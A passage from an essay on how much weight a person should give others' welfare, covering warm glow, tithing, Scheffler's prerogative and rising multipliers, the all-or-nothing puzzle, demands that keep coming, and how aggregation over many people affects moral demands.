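| Weight of 0.001 plus warm glow | $9,200 | $9,900 | $27,000 | $1,100 |
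| A tenth of income | $10,000 | $10,000 | $10,000 | $1,000 |
| Weight that falls with the share given | $1,000 | $9,100 | $50,000 | $1,800 |

### Adding the satisfaction of giving

In 1989 Andreoni suggested that people also enjoy the act of giving itself, which he called "warm glow". Ottoni-Wilhelm and colleagues write the combined motives as:

U = (1 − α − β) × ln(own consumption) + α × ln(charity's total) + β × ln(own gift)

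α measures concern for what the charity achieves and β measures warm glow. If α is zero, the donor gives a fraction β of her income, regardless of how much others give or how efficient the charity is. If β is zero, she cares only about the charity's total.

Experimenters separate the motives by measuring how much people cut their gifts when others give more. Ottoni-Wilhelm and colleagues describe an experiment by Bolton and Katok, who gave some people $18 to share with a recipient who had $2, and others $15 to share with a recipient who had $5. Someone who cared only about the final division would have given $3 less in the second case. On average, people reduced their gifts by only about 74 per cent of that amount.

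In their own experiment, Ottoni-Wilhelm and colleagues paired each participant with a child whose home had suffered a fire. A foundation donated money to buy the child books, and only the participant could add to it. When the researchers increased the foundation's donation with money taken from the participant's budget, participants cut their own gifts almost dollar for dollar if the donation was small, but by less if it was large. This fits a combination of altruism and pleasure in giving, since the child's need becomes less pressing as the number of books grows, but the pleasure remains.

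Ribar and Wilhelm (2002), in *Altruistic and Joy-of-Giving Motivations in Charitable Behavior*, studied donations to 125 international relief and development organisations from 1986 to 1992. They found little sign that private donors gave less when the government gave more, and concluded that at the margin people gave only for the joy of giving. This doesn't follow if recipients vastly outnumber donors. Suppose all donors are like Maya and the government adds a dollar at no cost to them. With one donor for every recipient, they would together withdraw about 98 cents. With one donor for every thousand recipients, they would withdraw about 5 cents, even though none of them gives for the joy of giving.

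The table's second rule uses a weight of 0.001 and adds 0.1 × ln(own gift) to the usual formula. It avoids the extreme results only because the weight is so small. If Maya felt the same glow but kept her weight of 0.02, she would give about $54,000 and pass on 94 per cent of a raise.

Warm glow is part of a person's own welfare, so someone who counts it can keep a constant weight on other people's welfare. But she can no longer claim that this weight explains her giving. With a weight of 0.001 and no glow, she would give nothing when k is 1. With the glow, she gives $9,200 to a charity that delivers only ten cents of each dollar, mostly because she enjoys giving. The glow may explain why she gives, but it does little to justify giving that much, and she might stop enjoying it once she noticed how little the gift achieved.

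### Setting aside a share of income

A simpler rule is to give a fixed share of income, such as a tenth. The donor keeps nine tenths of any raise, and she won't be ruined by a false report that a charity is unusually effective, because such reports don't change how much she gives. The rule is also easy to remember and to check. She can still compare charities by how much good they do and send the whole tenth to the best one.

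A donor who always gives a tenth doesn't respond to how much good her giving does. A tenth of $100,000 fits a weight of 0.11 when k is 0.1, but only 0.0011 when k is 10, so the same gift implies less concern for others when the charity is better. Mulgan points out that if the required sacrifice never changes, a person need do no more to save the world than to cure a stranger's mild headache. The rule also implies different weights at different incomes. With k at 1, a tenth fits a weight of 0.056 for someone who earns $20,000 and 0.0011 for someone who earns $1 million, so the poorer donor acts as if she cared fifty times as much.

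A share of income is similar to the minimum that Blackorby and colleagues would let a person set for her own welfare, which they suggest could be a fraction of the welfare she would have if she acted selfishly. They also prove that when the only two groups are oneself and everyone else, any act that a weight between 0 and 1 selects is also the best act under some minimum. For example, Maya's gift of $50,000 at k = 1 is also what she would give if she insisted on keeping $50,000. But the two rules give different answers when k changes. If k rose to 10, her gift would stay at $50,000 under the minimum but rise to $95,000 under the weight. If k fell to 0.1, she would still give $50,000 under the minimum, because even then a dollar does more good for the recipients than for her.

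Mulgan doubts that an upper limit of this kind is enough. There may be no financial sacrifice so great that morality could never require it, and a limit high enough to be plausible would still allow very large demands. An upper limit also wouldn't help in Inefficient Oxfam, where the problem is that Affluent owes too little.

### Letting the weight vary

Margolis proposed that the weight should change with what a person has already done. According to Crawl Across the Ocean's *Selfishness, Altruism and Rationality, Part 2* (2010), he imagined that people want to contribute their fair share. The larger the share of their resources they have already spent unselfishly, the more weight they give their own interests when spending the rest. They also act more unselfishly when they can do more good for others compared with themselves. Margolis thought this kind of altruism would survive better in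 evolution than unlimited altruism because selfish people would find it harder to exploit.

This also explains why Smith still gives after someone else has given $10. His weight depends on his own contributions, and the stranger's gift doesn't count towards them.

The last row of the table shows a simple version of this rule, where the weight is 0.001 divided by the share of income already given. The weight is 0.1 for a person who has given 1 per cent and 0.01 for one who has given 10 per cent. Someone who follows this rule responds to the charity's efficiency, but less sharply than someone with a constant weight, and she keeps most of a raise. She also gives a larger share of her income as she gets richer, as Margolis expected. Mulgan prefers a similar compromise, with a multiplier that rises more slowly than the stakes.

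This leads to the waste described in the exchange-rate argument. In January, when she has given 1 per cent of her income, she will give to a charity with a k of 0.2. By December she has given 10 per cent, and she refuses a charity with a k of 1, although the dollar she gave in January would have done five times as much good there. She can avoid this by deciding on the whole year's giving at once and sending all of it to the best charity she expects to find. But she then has to choose how long a period to plan for, since someone who starts counting from zero every January will give more over ten years than someone who counts everything she has ever given.

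## Using the weight as a permission instead of a goal

If Maya puts a weight of 0.02 on the recipients' welfare and the charity passes on every dollar, the formula picks out a single gift, $50,000. By that standard $40,000 is too little and $60,000 is too much. The second verdict is strange. Giving $10,000 more than she had to may be unusually generous, but few people would say she shouldn't have done it.

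The problem comes from treating the weighted sum as a goal. Maya could instead treat the weight as a limit on what she is morally required to do. In *The Rejection of Consequentialism*, Scheffler (1982) proposed such a permission, the "agent-centred prerogative". It lets people count their own interests up to M times as heavily as other people's, but never obliges them to. If M is 50, Maya must give at least $50,000. She may give more, up to $99,000, at which point she would be as poor as the people she is helping and even an impartial observer would want her to stop.

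### Scheffler's rule

Scheffler rejected a cruder arrangement, in which people would have to do as much good as possible half the time and could do whatever they liked the other half. It would split each person into "a perfect egoist and a perfect consequentialist", with nothing to restrain the egoist.

His own rule applies to every choice. A person may do the act they prefer, P, unless there is an alternative, A, that meets two conditions:

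- A has a better outcome than P when everyone's interests count equally.
- The total loss to others from doing P instead of A is more than M times the agent's loss from doing A instead of P.

On Ana's free Saturday, her neighbours lose 16 units of welfare if she rests, and she loses 8 if she helps. She may rest if M is at least 2. She may help whatever M is, because no alternative produces more total welfare. If her goal gave their welfare a weight of 0.3, she would have to rest.

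Dividing the rule's second condition by M turns it into the formula's comparison of weighted sums, with a = 1/M. The rule therefore forbids an act only if some alternative is better both at a weight of 1 and at a weight of 1/M. It always allows an act that ranks best at either weight, and it allows many acts in between.

Mulgan gives an example with three possible donations and an M of 6:

| Donation | Total value of the outcome | Cost to the donor |
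|---|---|---|
| All her money | 100 | 10 |
| Most of it | 99 | 1 |
| Nothing | 50 | 0 |

If the donor had to compare her choice only with the best option, giving everything, she could keep all her money, because giving nothing produces 50 units less and saves her 10, a ratio of 5 to 1. But giving most of it would produce 49 units more than giving nothing and cost her only 1. Scheffler's rule requires comparing an act with every better alternative, so it forbids giving nothing. She may give either most of her money or all of it, since going from most to all adds only 1 unit of value and costs her 9 more.

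Mulgan compares differences in total value with the donor's loss. Scheffler's wording refers to losses to others, which are slightly larger because they don't subtract what the donor saves. These losses come to 60, 50 and 10 units in the three comparisons, and the verdicts are the same. If the donor's goal gave others' welfare a weight of 1/6, she would have to give most of her money. Giving all of it would score the same as giving nothing, because the 60 units others gain, weighted at 1/6, would offset the 10 she loses.

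Mulgan also proves that the rule sets a minimum donation between nothing and everything only if each further dollar is a greater loss to the donor than the one before. If every dollar were the same loss to her and did the same good, she would either be free to give nothing or have to give everything.

Scheffler warned that the rule's mathematical precision is artificial, though he thought ordinary morality relies on rough weightings of this sort. The rule is also open to Mulgan's Wrong Facts objection.

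### Reasons that require and reasons that only permit

Ordinary reasons give much less of this freedom if they can require people to act. Suppose Ana's reason to pursue her own good is exactly ten times as strong as her reason to pursue anyone else's, and she can either keep 1 unit or give it up to benefit strangers. If both reasons can require her to act, she has a choice only when the strangers would gain exactly 10 units. Thomas Hurka sets out this point of Shelly Kagan's in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Demands and Permissions/Prerogatives*.

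| Strangers' gain | If her own reason can require | If it can only permit |
|---|---|---|
| 9 units | She must keep the unit | She may do either |
| 10 units | She may do either | She may do either |
| 11 units | She must give it up | She must give it up |

A permissive reason, by contrast, only cancels a duty. If it is strong enough to cancel a duty to bring strangers 10 units, it can also cancel the weaker duty to bring them 9, 5 or 2. It never creates a duty to keep the unit, so Ana may always give it up. She is free to choose either way at every ratio up to 1 to 10, even though the cutoff is exact.

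In *Does Consequentialism Demand Too Much?* (1984), Kagan used a similar argument against Thomas Nagel, who had explained the freedom to favour oneself by saying that personal reasons often outweigh impartial ones. Kagan replied that if they do, it is mysterious how anyone could be free to sacrifice their own interests for others.

Defenders of requiring reasons have two main answers. Parfit held that the two kinds of reason can't be compared precisely, so they tie over a range instead of at a single point. Hurka doubts that the freedom to favour oneself depends on this imprecision, because that freedom would then vanish if the reasons turned out to be precisely comparable. Others judge acts twice, once by all of a person's reasons and once by moral reasons alone. On one such view, when strangers would gain 9, Ana should, all things considered, keep her unit, but morality permits her to give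 it up. Her generosity would then be both moral and unreasonable, which is hard to believe of an ordinary kindness.

The permissive view has its own problem. Suppose Ana turns down a free holiday that she would love and nobody else wants. We would naturally call her foolish. But if her own good is special only in that she is permitted to favor it, she has no personal reason to take the holiday. Her mistake is then the same one she would make by withholding the holiday from a stranger, which is failing to do good that she could easily have done.

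### What could justify the permission

Scheffler's justification starts from the fact that people care about their own projects far more than an impartial observer would. He thought a moral theory could reasonably respond to this either by counting the pain of abandoning a project as part of the total to maximise, or by freeing people from having to maximise the total.

Kagan accepted the first response but found no argument for the second. The fact that people don't usually promote the overall good doesn't show that they needn't. If caring more about one's own projects justified full independence from the impartial view, the result would be egoism. Scheffler rejects egoism, so he needs a reason for granting only partial independence. Kagan suggested two possible arguments. A requirement that people lack the motivation to follow may not be a genuine requirement, and commitments and close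 relationships may be valuable enough to protect. He wasn't sure that either argument could be made to work.

Hurka describes other attempts to justify the permission. Perhaps a person's body and time wouldn't really belong to them if they had to surrender both whenever others would gain slightly more. Perhaps people who always had to do what was best would matter only as means to good results. These arguments support some permission but don't settle how large it should be. An M of 2 would still be very demanding and an M of 100 much less so, and the idea of owning one's time gives no reason to choose one over the other.

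### Harming others for one's own gain

Kagan's better-known objection is that Scheffler's rule allows too much. The rule measures how much others lose but ignores how they come to lose it. Most people think Ana needn't spend $10,000 to save a stranger's life, so M must be large enough to let her keep the money. But then, Kagan argues, the rule also lets her kill her uncle to inherit $10,000, since in both cases she is $10,000 better off and someone else is dead. An M small enough to forbid the murder would also require her to pay to save the stranger.

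The formula does worse as a goal, because a weight low enough to justify Ana keeping the money would also make the murder the best thing for her to do.

Scheffler replied, in an essay added to the revised edition of his book, that the two sums are not worth the same to Ana. The $10,000 she would get by murder comes with fear, self-loathing and the risk of prison, and perhaps with damage to her capacity to live a fulfilling life. She may lose nothing by giving it up, so the rule needn't let her kill for it. Mulgan points out that this protects the uncle only from people with normal feelings, and that a killer without remorse would have a wider permission than anyone else. Scheffler answered that a lack of qualms doesn't prove that the killing is in the killer's interest. But even if murder is always bad for the murderer, that is an odd explanation of why it is wrong.

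He also argued that a world in which people routinely killed for profit would be far worse than one in which they merely failed to rescue each other. That is true, but no single murder creates that world, and the rule assesses acts one at a time.

Scheffler's last proposal was to build the distinction into the rule, so that people may favour themselves only when they don't harm anyone. This was the original version in his doctoral dissertation, but he had dropped it because he thought any argument for it would also support a ban on harming one person to prevent greater harm to others, which he found hard to justify. He later changed his mind. Rules against harming are easier to teach and obey than rules that require people to prevent harm, so they may be a sensible limit on self-serving acts. Mulgan asks why the same practical advantages wouldn't also count against harming people for the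 greater good.

Most moral theories include a separate and stronger duty not to harm, and Hurka considers how the permission might weigh against it. Suppose that intentionally killing an innocent person is wrong unless it saves at least 100 others, and that Ana may count her own life as ten. Saving only herself could then never justify killing someone, but she might be allowed to kill one person to save herself and 90 others. Many philosophers reject even that. They then have to explain why a cost to Ana can cancel a duty to help but not a duty to refrain from harm. On either view, the multiplier can't replace a rule against harming, just as the altruism weight couldn't represent the respect for other people that Schmidtz described.

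### A multiplier that rises with the cost

Mulgan, Frances Kamm and Theron Pummer have all proposed multipliers that rise with the cost to the agent. With a rising multiplier, someone could take an electric shock to spare six strangers the same shock but refuse to die for six strangers, which is hard to justify with a constant weight. In Hurka's illustration, a person may refuse to suffer a headache only if others would gain less than five times as much as the headache costs. They may refuse to lose their legs or their life if others would gain less than twenty or thirty times as much. The equivalent altruism weights are 0.2 for the headache and between 0.03 and 0.05 for the legs or life. Some costs, such as being tortured to death, might have no limit, so that a person could refuse them however many lives were at stake.

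Mulgan shows with a small example that no constant multiplier can produce the same pattern. An agent has three options:

| Option | Total value of the outcome | Cost to the agent |
|---|---|---|
| Large sacrifice | 100 | 17 |
| Moderate sacrifice | 75 | 10 |
| No sacrifice | 50 | 0 |

Her first ten units of cost count double, and each further unit counts five times. The large sacrifice then has a weighted cost of 20 + 35 = 55, which exceeds the 50 units of value it would add, so she needn't make it. The moderate sacrifice has a weighted cost of 20 and would add 25 units of value, so she must make at least that sacrifice.

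With a constant multiplier, she could do nothing instead of making the large sacrifice only if M were at least about 2.94. But the moderate sacrifice would then have a weighted cost above 29, so she could refuse that too. Her permissions would be odd if M were exactly 3. She could do nothing or make the large sacrifice, but not the moderate one, because going from moderate to large would add 25 units of benefit at a weighted cost of only 21.

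Mulgan also considers keeping M constant and letting the value at stake count for less as it grows. A rising multiplier fits his judgements better when two people could do equal good through different sacrifices, while discounting the value fits better when their sacrifices are equal but the good they could do differs. He suspects that the best theory would do both, but he develops only the rising multiplier, partly for simplicity. Under that multiplier, a tenfold rise in a charity's efficiency still increases what a donor must give up, but the last thing she must give up is less than ten times as valuable to her as before.

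Some permissions don't depend on welfare. Suppose Ana is choosing between two careers that would suit her equally well, and one would help others slightly more. She would lose nothing by taking the more helpful one, and zero multiplied by any M is zero, so Scheffler's rule requires her to take it. Pummer and Seana Shiffrin think she may choose the other, because people are entitled to decide the main course of their own lives. The multiplier could represent this only by counting less freedom as a loss to Ana, even when it makes her life go no worse.

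### Giving up more than others gain

Ana has one ticket to a play. She would get 10 units of welfare from seeing it and her friend would get 9, but she gives him the ticket. This is wrong under impartial utilitarianism because it reduces total welfare by 1. It is also wrong under Scheffler's rule, which lets Ana count her own interests more heavily than other people's but never less. By common sense, there is nothing wrong with it unless her friend would gain vastly less than she loses.

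Scheffler's appeal to people's special concern for their own projects might explain why they may favour themselves, but not why they may disfavour themselves. Hurka thinks a defender of prerogatives can set that justification aside and add a second permission, to count one's own good somewhat less than other people's. In his example, a person may prefer 1 unit of good for themselves to as many as 10 for a stranger, and 1 unit for a stranger to as many as 2 for themselves. In the formula, they may act on any weight from 0.1 to 2 on the stranger's good.

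Hurka and Esther Shubert called this range a "moving band" in a 2012 paper, because it shifts with the person helped. Suppose a mother's duty to benefit her child is five times as strong as her duty to benefit a stranger. Her permission to favour herself is as strong as before, so she may refuse to give up 1 unit only if her child would gain no more than 2. She may also give up 3 or 4 units so that her child gains 1. The band of weights runs from 0.1 to 2 for a stranger and from 0.5 to 3 or 4 for her child.

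A parent who could give up 1 unit to bring someone else 5 would therefore have to do it for her child but not for a stranger. This fits how people usually talk about parents better than a single high weight does. A parent who gives up a great deal for a small benefit to her child seems devoted rather than mistaken, and a parent who refuses a small sacrifice for her child seems worse than a stranger who refuses the same sacrifice.

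The upper limit for strangers is less convincing. On these figures, a woman who gives up 3 units so that a stranger gains 1 acts wrongly, although only she is worse off. Her choice may be foolish, but it is unclear whom she has wronged.

### The all-or-nothing problem

In 2017, the philosopher Joe Horton published a puzzle about cases where the same sacrifice can do more or less good. Two children are in mortal danger. You can do nothing, lose your arms to save one of them, or lose your arms to save both. Doing nothing seems permissible, because losing your arms is a terrible sacrifice. Saving only one seems wrong, because you could save both without losing anything more. But if doing nothing is permissible and saving one is wrong, it seems to follow that you ought to save neither child rather than save one.

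Scheffler's rule gives the same two verdicts. Suppose you would lose 100 units by losing your arms, each child's life is worth 800, and M is 20. If you do nothing, the children lose 1,600 units, which is less than 20 × 100, so you may do nothing. If you save only one, the other child loses 800 and you are spared nothing, so you may not do that. A constant M of 3 led to a similar gap in the middle of Mulgan's example.

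A weight of 1/20 gives a worse answer when used as a goal. Doing nothing scores 0, saving both scores −100 + 80 = −20, and saving one scores −100 + 40 = −60. A person with this goal must therefore let both children die.

In Horton's solution, what you must do depends on what you are willing to do. If you are unwilling to lose your arms for anybody, you may do nothing. If you are willing to lose them for one child, losing them no longer excuses you from saving both, so you must save both. If you won't save both, saving one is the next best thing.

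Pummer (2019), in *All or Nothing, but If Not All, Next Best or Nothing*, raises two difficulties for Horton's view. Anyone who makes a sacrifice must have been willing to make it, so on this view nobody who makes one goes beyond their duty. Ungenerous people also have weaker duties. Suppose two people each let the children die, one after agonising over it and one without ever considering helping. On Horton's view, only the first, who was willing to help, acted wrongly.

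Pummer instead rejects the step from "saving one is wrong" to "save neither rather than one". He imagines that you can save a hundred children by pressing a button that will drop you into a pit of red-hot coals. A second button would do the same but also prevent another child from losing a foot. You may refuse to press either. Pressing the first is wrong, since the second does more good at no extra cost to you. But it would be absurd to tell someone who won't press the second button that they must let a hundred children die. Pummer concludes that permissions can be conditional. If you are not going to save everyone you could, you may save fewer or nobody.

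Muñoz (2021), in *Three Paradoxes of Supererogation*, explains how a wrong act can be better than a permissible one. He gives each option two scores, one for the reasons in its favour and one for the prerogative to choose it:

| Option | Reasons | Prerogative |
|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 1 | 10 |
| Save one | 5 | 0 |
| Save both | 10 | 0 |

An option is obligatory if the reasons for it outweigh the combined reasons and prerogative for each alternative. Saving both children scores 10 and doing nothing scores 11, counting the prerogative, so you may do nothing. Saving one scores only 5, so it isn't justified when you could save both. But there is still more reason to save one child than none. The puzzle arises only if we use a single scale to judge both how good an act is and whether it is permissible.

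Muñoz applies the same idea to a puzzle of Kamm's. You have promised to meet a friend at a café, and on the way you pass a collapsing building with someone trapped inside. You may break your promise in order to rescue them, even though you would be injured. You may also decline to rescue them, to avoid the injury. But you may not break your promise just to sit outside. If each option had one score and you always had to choose the highest, the rescue would tie with keeping the promise and with sitting outside, so those two would tie as well. Those two don't tie, because the injury excuses you from the rescue but not from going to the café.

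The problem also affects donors. Suppose Ana may keep £1,000 for herself, but considers giving it to a charity that does half as much good as another. Under Scheffler's rule, she may keep the money but may not give it to the weaker charity, unless choosing the better one would require a further sacrifice from her. Under Pummer's conditional permission, it doesn't follow that she should keep it. If she isn't going to support the better charity, supporting the weaker one is no worse than supporting neither.

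### Demands that keep coming

Someone who saves a drowning child usually has no one else to save right away, but someone who gives $1,000 to a famine charity can immediately save another person with another $1,000, and then another. Suppose M is 10 and each gift benefits others by more than ten times what the giver loses. She must then make every gift, although together they may ruin her.

Judging the whole series at once doesn't help if M stays the same, because if each gift does more than ten times as much good as the agent gives up, so does the series. A multiplier that rises with the size of each separate sacrifice doesn't help much either. In Mulgan's example, the agent could refuse to go from the moderate sacrifice to the large one because the extra 7 units counted five times. If she faced that step as a new choice and started counting from zero, those units would count only double.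 Their weighted total would be 14, less than the 25 units at stake, so she would have to make the larger sacrifice.

Garrett Cullity argues for a limit on these demands in a different way. Suppose it is wrong for Ana to spend $1,000 on her own pleasures when she could give it away. The people she helps will spend some of the money on their own pleasures, which must be just as wrong. Cullity argues that morality can't require her to help others do wrong, so both she and they must be free to spend something on themselves. Hurka answers, following Richard Arneson, that a pleasure is still good for the person who has it, even if they ought to have given the money away. Someone poorer also gets more out of the same $1,000. The argument therefore doesn't refute a demanding morality, and even if it did, it wouldn't show how much Ana may keep.

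One solution is to limit the total that morality can require over a lifetime, but a person who had reached the limit would be allowed to refuse to spend a dollar to save a child. Pummer prefers to let the multiplier rise with what a person gives up over their life. Pummer (2023) uses this in *Frequent Rescues* to explain why someone who constantly comes across strangers in danger needn't take every opportunity to help, though she must take some.

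Suppose that Ana gives up 1 unit in each rescue and saves someone 50, and that M starts at 10 and rises by 1 for each unit she gives up. She must keep going until M reaches 50, after forty rescues. A lifetime limit of 40 units would let her stop at the same point. But if she could then save a forty-first person with a phone call that took only 0.1 units from her, the ratio would be 500 to 1, and the rising multiplier would require her to make the call.

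Hurka thinks the adjustment should also work in reverse. A person who has wrongly refused many chances to help may have to accept one whose benefit to others is only nine times their own loss, though someone with a better record could decline it. He suggests that people who take up charity work in retirement, after decades of working mostly for themselves, may be responding to this. He would limit the adjustment in both directions, so that someone who has already done a great deal must still save a drowning child even if it dirties their clothes, and someone who has done very little doesn't have to die to save two strangers.

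Counting only past sacrifices would be wasteful in the same way as a weight that falls after each gift, because Ana could refuse an offer at age sixty that did more good than one she had to accept at twenty. Pummer avoids this by including the sacrifices a person will make later. Suppose Ana expects thirty chances to help at a ratio of 100 to 1 and thirty at 30 to 1, each requiring her to give up 1 unit. If she takes only the better thirty, she gives up 30 units over her life and M is 40. She must accept all the offers at 100 to 1 and may refuse all the others, whatever order they arrive in. The multiplier is then constant through her life, but it depends on which opportunities her life will contain, which she can only guess at when she is twenty.

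Morality can still be demanding when the weight is a permission. Pummer's *The Rules of Rescue* (2023) concludes that many people must help others over their lives at least as much as they would have as effective altruists, who try to do as much good as they can with the resources they set aside for others.

Douglas Portmore also judges whole lives, but he starts from what is rational. On his view, an act is rational if it belongs to some possible course of life with a reasonable balance between altruism and self-interest. Ana can volunteer at a food bank today and rest tomorrow, or the reverse, so volunteering and resting are both rational today. She needs no permissive reason for her choice, because her freedom comes from being able to do the two in either order.

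Hurka raises two problems for this view. Someone who dies to save two strangers cannot restore the balance later, so Portmore has to call the sacrifice irrational, and he does. A saint who gives away almost everything, year after year, also lives an irrational life on this view. Yet nearly every gift she makes is rational, because at the time she could still have balanced it by being selfish later. It is odd that a series of rational acts should add up to an irrational life, especially a saint's.

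Judging plans instead of single acts prevents the waste that a range of permissible weights allowed, as when Ana gave up 10 units to bring strangers 11 and then refused to give up 1 to bring them 15. With an M of 20, Scheffler's rule allows each choice on its own. But if she knew about both offers beforehand, no value of M would make the pair permissible, because the opposite choices would have been better for both her and the strangers. She can still be more generous in some years than in others, as long as she couldn't have done more for others at less cost to herself.

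## Applying the weight to large numbers of people

A constant weight puts no upper limit on what Ana may have to give up, because there is no limit to how many people a choice could help. Suppose she puts a weight of 0.001 on strangers' welfare, and every life, including hers, is worth the same number of units. A thousand strangers' lives then count for as much as hers, and 1,001 count for more. A smaller weight only raises the threshold, so with a weight of one in a million, she should die to save 1,000,001 people.

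Small benefits to enough people can outweigh her life too. Say she has 40 healthy years ahead of her, and each of n strangers would gain 0.0001 of a year, or about 53 minutes. With a = 0.001, their gains are worth 0.0000001 × n years to her, which exceeds 40 when n exceeds 400 million. In general, n people who each gain g outweigh a loss of L to her when n is greater than L/(a × g). Such an n exists for any positive a and g, however small.

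The blog post *A gentle primer on caring, including in strange senses, with applications* describes a mother who gives her partner and each of her children a weight of 0.5 and everybody else 0.0001. She would die to save slightly more than 10,000 strangers. By the same weights, she would also let one of her children die to save slightly more than 5,000.

Choices with such large numbers may be more common than they seem. Mogensen, in *Moral demands and the far future*, points out that if the planet supports at least a billion people for another billion years, at least 10^16 people (ten million billion) could live in the future. If Ana counts each of those lives as a benefit, then at a weight of 0.001 she should die to lower the risk of human extinction by anything more than one in ten trillion. She would face similar demands even if there were no reason to create happy people. Infantile Tay-Sachs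 disease, which kills children after short lives full of suffering, affects about one newborn in 320,000. Among 10^16 people there would be more than 30 billion cases, so preventing one case in ten million would spare about 3,000 children.

### Whether to accept the result

The best reason to accept that Ana should die to save 1,001 strangers is that the last of them has as much to lose as the first. If she gives the first some weight because of what death would take from him, she has the same reason to give weight to each of the others. Her threshold might even seem too high, since a weight of 0.001 also implies that she should let 999 people die to save herself.

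Adding up small concerns also explains how someone can reasonably support a redistributive law without giving the same money away on her own. *A gentle primer on caring* describes a law that takes $100 from each of ten million rich people and gives it to ten million people who are a hundred times poorer. If welfare is the logarithm of wealth, each $100 does about a hundred times as much good for the person who gets it. A rich citizen will give $100 on her own only if her weight is above 0.01. But she will favour the law if her weight is above about one in a billion, because the same personal loss brings about ten million gifts instead of one. The post's guess is that many reasonable people have weights between these two thresholds.

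Other people think a fixed weight doesn't give them the protection they wanted from a partial ideal, because large enough numbers always outweigh it. Some also doubt that gains to many people can add up to outweigh a large loss to one. *Us and Them* (Schumacher, Kesternich et al., 2014) cites a survey in which about half the respondents thought a poor person shouldn't lose £1 to bring £100 to each of any number of rich people, however many there were.

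But letting the weight fall as the number of people grows is a clumsy response to that doubt. Someone who objects to dying so that 400 million people can each live another 53 minutes is objecting to how small each benefit is. A weight that depends only on how many people a choice affects would discount these people by the same factor as 400 million people who would otherwise die.

Feelings are not a reliable guide either. The essay *Scope Insensitivity* reports an experiment in which three groups of people said how much they would pay to save 2,000, 20,000 or 200,000 birds from drowning in oil. They answered $80, $78 and $88, so the amount per bird fell from 4 cents to less than a twentieth of a cent. According to the essay, people picture a single exhausted bird and respond to that picture. An online discussion, *What ethical principles can we use to decide between "Shut Up and Multiply"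 and "Shut Up and Divide"?*, asks why we should trust our strong response to one victim over our weak response to a multitude. Someone could multiply the 4 cents by 200,000 and pay $8,000, or divide the $88 by 200,000 and care very little about any single bird. Both methods give a constant weight, so the dispute is about its size.

### Three ways to let the weight fall

The simplest alternative puts a weight b on the average welfare of the n other people:

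U = u(self) + b × (average of others' u) = u(self) + (b/n) × (sum of others' u)

Each person's weight is now b/n, so it halves when the number of people doubles. If b is 0.5, no number of people can outweigh Ana's life, as long as nobody else has more to lose than she does. Ana should then let the rest of humanity die rather than die herself, which is much harder to accept than the conclusion that she should die for 1,001 people.

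The rule is also unclear until Ana says whom n includes. If it includes everyone alive, about 8 billion people, the weight on each person is practically constant and almost zero. A child's remaining 80 years would count for less than a fifth of a second of Ana's own life. If n includes only the people a choice affects, Ana runs into the splitting problem described below. And if her choices change how many people exist, averaging can favour adding someone whose life is worse than nothing over adding people whose lives are worth living. In an example from *Egyptians, Aliens, and Okies* (Tarsney, Geruso and Spears, 2023), ten people each have a welfare of 10. Adding one person with a welfare of −1 lowers the average to 9, while adding two people, each with a welfare of 1, lowers it to 8.5.

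Economists who study family size use a formula in which the weight falls more slowly. In Becker and Barro's *A Reformulation of the Economic Theory of Fertility* (1988), altruistic parents choose how many children to have, and their concern for each child falls as they have more:

U(parent) = u(parent) + α × n^(−ε) × (sum of the children's U)

Here α is the weight on an only child, and ε, between 0 and 1, sets how fast the weight on each child falls as the number of children grows. If α is 0.6 and ε is 0.5, an only child has a weight of 0.6, each of four children has 0.3 and each of nine has 0.2. The children's combined weight still rises, from 0.6 to 1.2 to 1.8. When ε is 0, the weight on each child is constant, and when ε is 1, the parent cares about the children's average welfare.

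This may help explain why parents stop having children, but it is an odd standard for how they should treat the ones they have. A mother with one son would give up 5 units to bring him 10. After his three sisters are born, she would refuse the same trade, although he would gain just as much.

People treat strangers in a similar way. In *Giving gifts to groups*, Andreoni (2007) had 120 people each make 24 decisions about dividing tokens between themselves and one to nine others. On average, a benefit of x for each of n people was worth as much to the giver as a benefit of n^0.68 × x for one person, which corresponds to an ε of 0.32. Giving two people a dollar each was therefore worth about as much as giving one person $1.60. Among the 109 participants whose preferences he estimated, 17 per cent cared about the total that others received, 25 per cent about the average, and the rest fell in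 between. He extended the estimate well beyond his experiment and calculated that the 1,001st dollar of benefit would be worth only 7 cents to the giver.

The falling weight raises the number of lives needed to outweigh Ana's, but a large enough number still does. If she gives one stranger a weight of 0.001, it takes more than about 26,000 lives with Andreoni's estimate of ε, and more than a million if ε is 0.5.

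The third alternative applies a concave function, one whose slope falls as it rises, to the total welfare of others. With the square root, the formula is:

U = u(self) + √T, where T is the sum of others' u

If Ana values others' total welfare T at √T, one more unit for a stranger is worth about 1/(2√T) to her, which is 0.05 when T is 100 and 0.005 when T is 10,000. The square root has no upper limit, so large enough numbers of people can still outweigh her own welfare. A function such as 50 × T/(T + 1,000) limits what others' welfare can add to her overall utility to 50 units, but it makes her almost indifferent to further gains for others once T is large. Doubling T from 10,000 to 20,000 would be worth only about 2 units to her.

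Unlike the usual formula, the concave function also needs a zero point for welfare. Scoring a neighbour's welfare 50 units higher in every outcome raises T and so lowers the weight Ana gives everyone.

### Why unaffected people should not matter

Suppose Ana can give up 0.02 units to bring a stranger 1 unit. Under the square-root rule, she should do it if T is 100 and refuse if T is 10,000. In both cases, the stranger needs help just as much and Ana gives up the same amount. The only difference is how well other people are doing, and her choice has no effect on them.

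This violates separability, the condition that a choice between options doesn't depend on the welfare of people the options don't affect. If Ana's overall utility is u(self) plus some function of T, separability requires that function to be a straight line. The function's slope at T is the rate at which she trades her own welfare for Ben's. Raising Carla's welfare raises T, so the slope must be the same at every T for Carla's welfare not to affect that trade. The function is then a × T, the usual formula. Harsanyi's theorem reaches the same result from conditions on gambles, which this argument doesn't use.

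Defenders of separability often appeal to an objection that the philosopher Jeff McMahan raised against average utilitarianism in 1981 and Parfit later illustrated with ancient Egypt. If the average includes everyone who ever lived, whether it is good to have a child depends partly on how well the ancient Egyptians lived. The square-root rule has the same defect. If T includes everyone who ever lived, a discovery that the Egyptians were happier than anyone thought would slightly reduce what Ana owes a drowning child.

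She could count only people alive now. Tarsney and colleagues criticise a similar restriction, in which each life affects only the average for people born at about the same time. They imagine an ancient Mesoamerican deciding whether to have a child. Egyptians were alive at the same time, but she couldn't have known they existed, and their welfare seems as irrelevant to her decision as to ours.

They concede that some violations of separability are much less strange. Someone who objects to inequality among people who trade with each other or share a government might think that a neighbour's welfare affects what a person ought to get. This doesn't support the square-root rule, which also counts people who have no such ties. And an egalitarian would be especially keen to help a stranger when everyone else is thriving, which is when Ana's rule gives the stranger the least weight.

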